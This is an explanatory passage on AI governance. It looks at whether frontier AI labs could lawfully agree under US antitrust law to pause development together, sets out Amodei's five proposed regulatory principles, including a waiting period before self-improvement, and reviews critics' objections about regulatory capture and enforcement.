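### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Suppose the only three bakeries in a town each agree to bake no more than 100 loaves a day. Bread becomes scarce and its price rises. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning they don't consider the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per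 se.

A joint pause in AI development looks much like the bakers' agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, concludes that a court might hold the pause unlawful without asking whether it made anyone safer. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a good defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would harm many people who were not customers, but no company can count on that.

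Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective also make it legally dangerous, because firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating are all evidence of an agreement. The paired statements described earlier, in which each company promises to slow on 1 March if the other signs too, would solve the trust problem well, but the same firm commitments would make the agreement easy to prove in court.

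The table combines his assessments of different kinds of pause with the way American courts usually treat standards and exchanges of information.

| Form of restraint | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company slows by its own decision | Low | It has agreed nothing with a rival |
| Companies write shared safety standards | Fairly low | Courts usually weigh benefits against harms, unless the standard is a disguised limit on output |
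| Companies exchange information | Varies | Warnings about security flaws reveal little about competition, but training plans and release dates reveal a lot |
| Each company hires the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Medium | The contracts are separate, but one company's failed test can hold back another's product |
| Companies agree to pause together | High | The agreement directly limits output |
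| The law requires every company to pause | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

It is less clear how antitrust law would treat a public offer to slow down if others do. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, of using a public call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did. That statement probably carries much less legal risk because it concerned safety, not prices, and didn't ask for a deal on any particular product, but a cautious lawyer would still want to check the wording.

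The Trump administration might choose not to sue over a pause it liked, but state attorneys general still could, and so could customers, who can claim three times their losses. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court could deter companies even from cooperation that a judge would eventually allow.

### What could make cooperation lawful

The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. Felstead wants the new guidance to explain when the agencies would judge a coordinated pause under the rule of reason. This would help, but federal guidance doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs.

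Congress could provide firmer protection, as it has for other industries. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge a registered joint research project under the rule of reason, and the companies pay only single damages if they lose. But the law encourages joint development, so a joint promise not to develop something would fit it badly. The Defense Production Act comes closer, because it gives companies a defence against competition claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervises. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic, but nobody has tested it on a slowdown in AI.

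Felstead opposes a general exemption from competition law, since AI companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion. An agreement to delay the next model for safety would also let three companies keep selling their current models without fear of being overtaken. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law that sets out when developers must stop, though in June he saw no sign that one was coming. American competition law generally doesn't apply to joint requests to the government, so Altman and Amodei can lobby together for such a law even though they might not be allowed to agree on the same limit privately.

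### Amodei's five principles

In November, Amodei outlined a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He thinks self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone, and he compares the compulsory rules he wants to those for aircraft and medicines. Diario TI and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe five principles:

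- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable.
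- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** Regulators could block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he gives no figures for the levels.

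Unlike Anthropic's own policy, such a law would have an outside judge, and no company could rewrite it alone. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. Both provisions would make regulation harder to undo, because state rules and lawsuits would remain if a later Congress weakened the federal law.

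The waiting period would restrict companies more as development sped up. If a company finished a frontier model every 120 days, a 90-day wait would leave 30 days in which the newest model could help build the next one. Anthropic's current 14-day wait would leave 106 days. If the company finished a model every 60 days, a 90-day wait would prevent it from ever using its newest model for this work. Amodei wants this effect and compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

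But the law would need a precise definition of "much more capable". Suppose the wait applied only to a model that improved on the last one by more than five points on some index. A company could then release five models, each four points better than the one before, and gain 20 points without waiting. Regulators could prevent this by counting the total gain since the last wait. They would also need the usage records described above to know whether a company had secretly started using a new model.

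### Objections about capture and enforcement

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the regulator. He says Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Like the critics of regulatory capture mentioned earlier, he expects the largest companies to write the rules, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

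An agency that can block a training run could abuse that power, for example by delaying a company whose leaders had criticised the president. Amodei's proposal that regulators follow clear procedures only partly addresses this risk. Congress could also require the agency to give written reasons, allow quick appeals to a court and make each order expire unless the agency renewed it. Limiting the law to frontier companies doesn't stop the largest of them from influencing the rules.

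Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts expect the plan to still allow the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would avoid arguments about how long a company should wait, but someone would still have to judge whether a model was too powerful to control, ideally before anyone built it.

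Enforcement is also difficult because the government's own threats can be time-inconsistent. Congress might sincerely intend to block any unsafe model. But years later, an agency would have to block a particular model, perhaps from a company worth more than a trillion dollars, while the president warned that China was about to take the lead. The agency would be tempted to back down, like the government that had promised not to protect houses on the flood plain.

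Much would then depend on what happens if the agency does nothing. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it, whereas an AI company might be allowed to release a model unless the regulator stops it. Amodei's comparison with medicines suggests the stricter rule, but a power to block models could work either way, and the companies would have good reason to fight for the looser one.
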